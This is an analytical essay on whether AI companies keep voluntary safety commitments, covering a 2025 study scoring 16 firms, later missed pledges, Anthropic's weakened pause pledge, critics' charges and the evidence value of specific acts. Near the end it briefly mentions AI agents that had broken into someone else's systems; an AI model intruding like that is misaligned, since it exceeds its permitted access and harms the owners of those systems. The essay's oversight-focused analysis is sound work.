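In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies on testing, security and public trust. By July 2024, 16 companies had signed, but xAI had not. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

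OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22 and Meta 20. The average for all 16 companies was 16. The gaps at the top are too small to support a ranking, because only three indicators separate OpenAI from Microsoft, and the two researchers at first disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores, or about seven indicators per company.

The companies did worst on showing how they protect model weights. Eleven of them, including Meta, scored zero, and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The higher figure can't be right, because even if the other five companies each met two of the three indicators, the average for all 16 would be only 20.8 per cent.

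The study measures what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. The scores can't show whether a company would have done the same things without promising to, so a high score is compatible with any motive. The researchers recommend that future commitments be precise and publicly verifiable.

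The later record consists of individual cases. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to its team for controlling superhuman AI but never provided it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a pledge from the 2024 Seoul AI summit. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework by about three months. Microsoft confirmed to the New York Times in 2024 that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

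Anthropic has missed some smaller promises or made them less clear. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that an independent trust was supposed to have appointed three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024 but appeared to have fallen short. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that the company also took down several of its 2023 White House commitments, apparently without notice. Their removal makes them harder for others to enforce, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic has stopped keeping them.

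Anthropic made its most serious change in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework. Anthropic had promised in the policy to halt work on new models if their abilities outpaced its safeguards. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the third version weakened this pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

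Anthropic can reasonably cite the prisoner's dilemma in its defence, but it knew it had competitors when it made the pledge. The timing also looks bad, because it changed the pledge in the same month that it began holding back Mythos as too dangerous to release. It may have seen that the pledge was about to constrain it. Holding Mythos back doesn't fully answer this concern, because the old pledge covered developing new models and Anthropic kept developing them.

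According to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI have only partly kept their September promise of embedded evaluators. Both have let evaluators in, he says, but haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Amodei says only that the work has begun. thezvi also points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's law that is separate from its own safety policy, which suggests that a framework published to meet a legal duty may not show the rules a company actually follows.

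### The sceptics and the replies

In October 2025, long before this year's essays, Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, rejected the charge, writing that in his experience people like Clark and Amodei weren't faking their beliefs. His many years of covering companies give his judgement some weight, but it is one reporter's impression.

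Other critics accept that Anthropic's staff are sincere but object to what the company does. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti quotes, argues that by building AI itself, Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it. Amodei replies that a careful company can raise standards throughout the industry. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. This could well work for practices that are easy to copy, but it would do less to make a rival delay a profitable model.

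The prospectus supports the sceptics' case better than the essays do. thezvi interprets it to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow frontier development unilaterally. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

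Amodei answers that only a law can slow everyone at once, and the prospectus is consistent with that. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi agrees that it sometimes does this, but not always.

OpenAI has a different reply to the charge of regulatory capture. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said in September that federal rules should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems and should reduce the concentration of power. The FRONTIER Act's tiers would already do much of this, so OpenAI could back up its statement by endorsing the rest of the bill.

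### Which acts separate the companies

The strongest evidence of commitment in these records is a company holding back a finished model when no incident forced it to. Anthropic did this with Mythos, and OpenAI came close with GPT-6.1 Astra. An uncommitted company might also hold a model back for fear of lawsuits, but it would usually look first for a restricted product it could sell widely.

Anthropic's election spending is also fairly good evidence of commitment, because it supported candidates who could impose burdens on the company and it risked further trouble with a hostile administration. If half of committed companies would spend money this way but only one in ten uncommitted companies would, an observer who started at 50 per cent should become about 83 per cent confident that the company is committed. Sacks might think four in ten uncommitted companies would do so, because he thinks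 the rules would help Anthropic. If he also started at 50 per cent, he should become only about 56 per cent confident.

A company's written support for a government power over its own models comes next. Anthropic has included such a power in a framework and a draft bill. OpenAI has not taken a settled public position, and Google prefers self-certification. Anthropic's October draft bill would be better evidence if it were as strong as its June framework. By the same reasoning, the weakened pledge to pause is the strongest evidence against Anthropic, because an uncommitted company would especially want to escape a promise that might soon stop it from training a model.

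Either kind of company could have taken many of the other actions. Signing a voluntary accord requires almost no sacrifice, and a record lobbying budget could fund work for or against a bill. Any sensible company would pause after its agents had broken into someone else's systems. A good score on the 2023 commitments mostly shows that a company publishes a lot. Embedded evaluators will also stay in this ambiguous group until the companies disclose who can dismiss the evaluators and what the evaluators may publish.

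The six-week delay also belongs here for now, because outsiders can't verify it and Anthropic may have benefited from it. The company could change that by letting an outside evaluator see the original training schedule and by publishing, before January, the conditions the next model has to meet.
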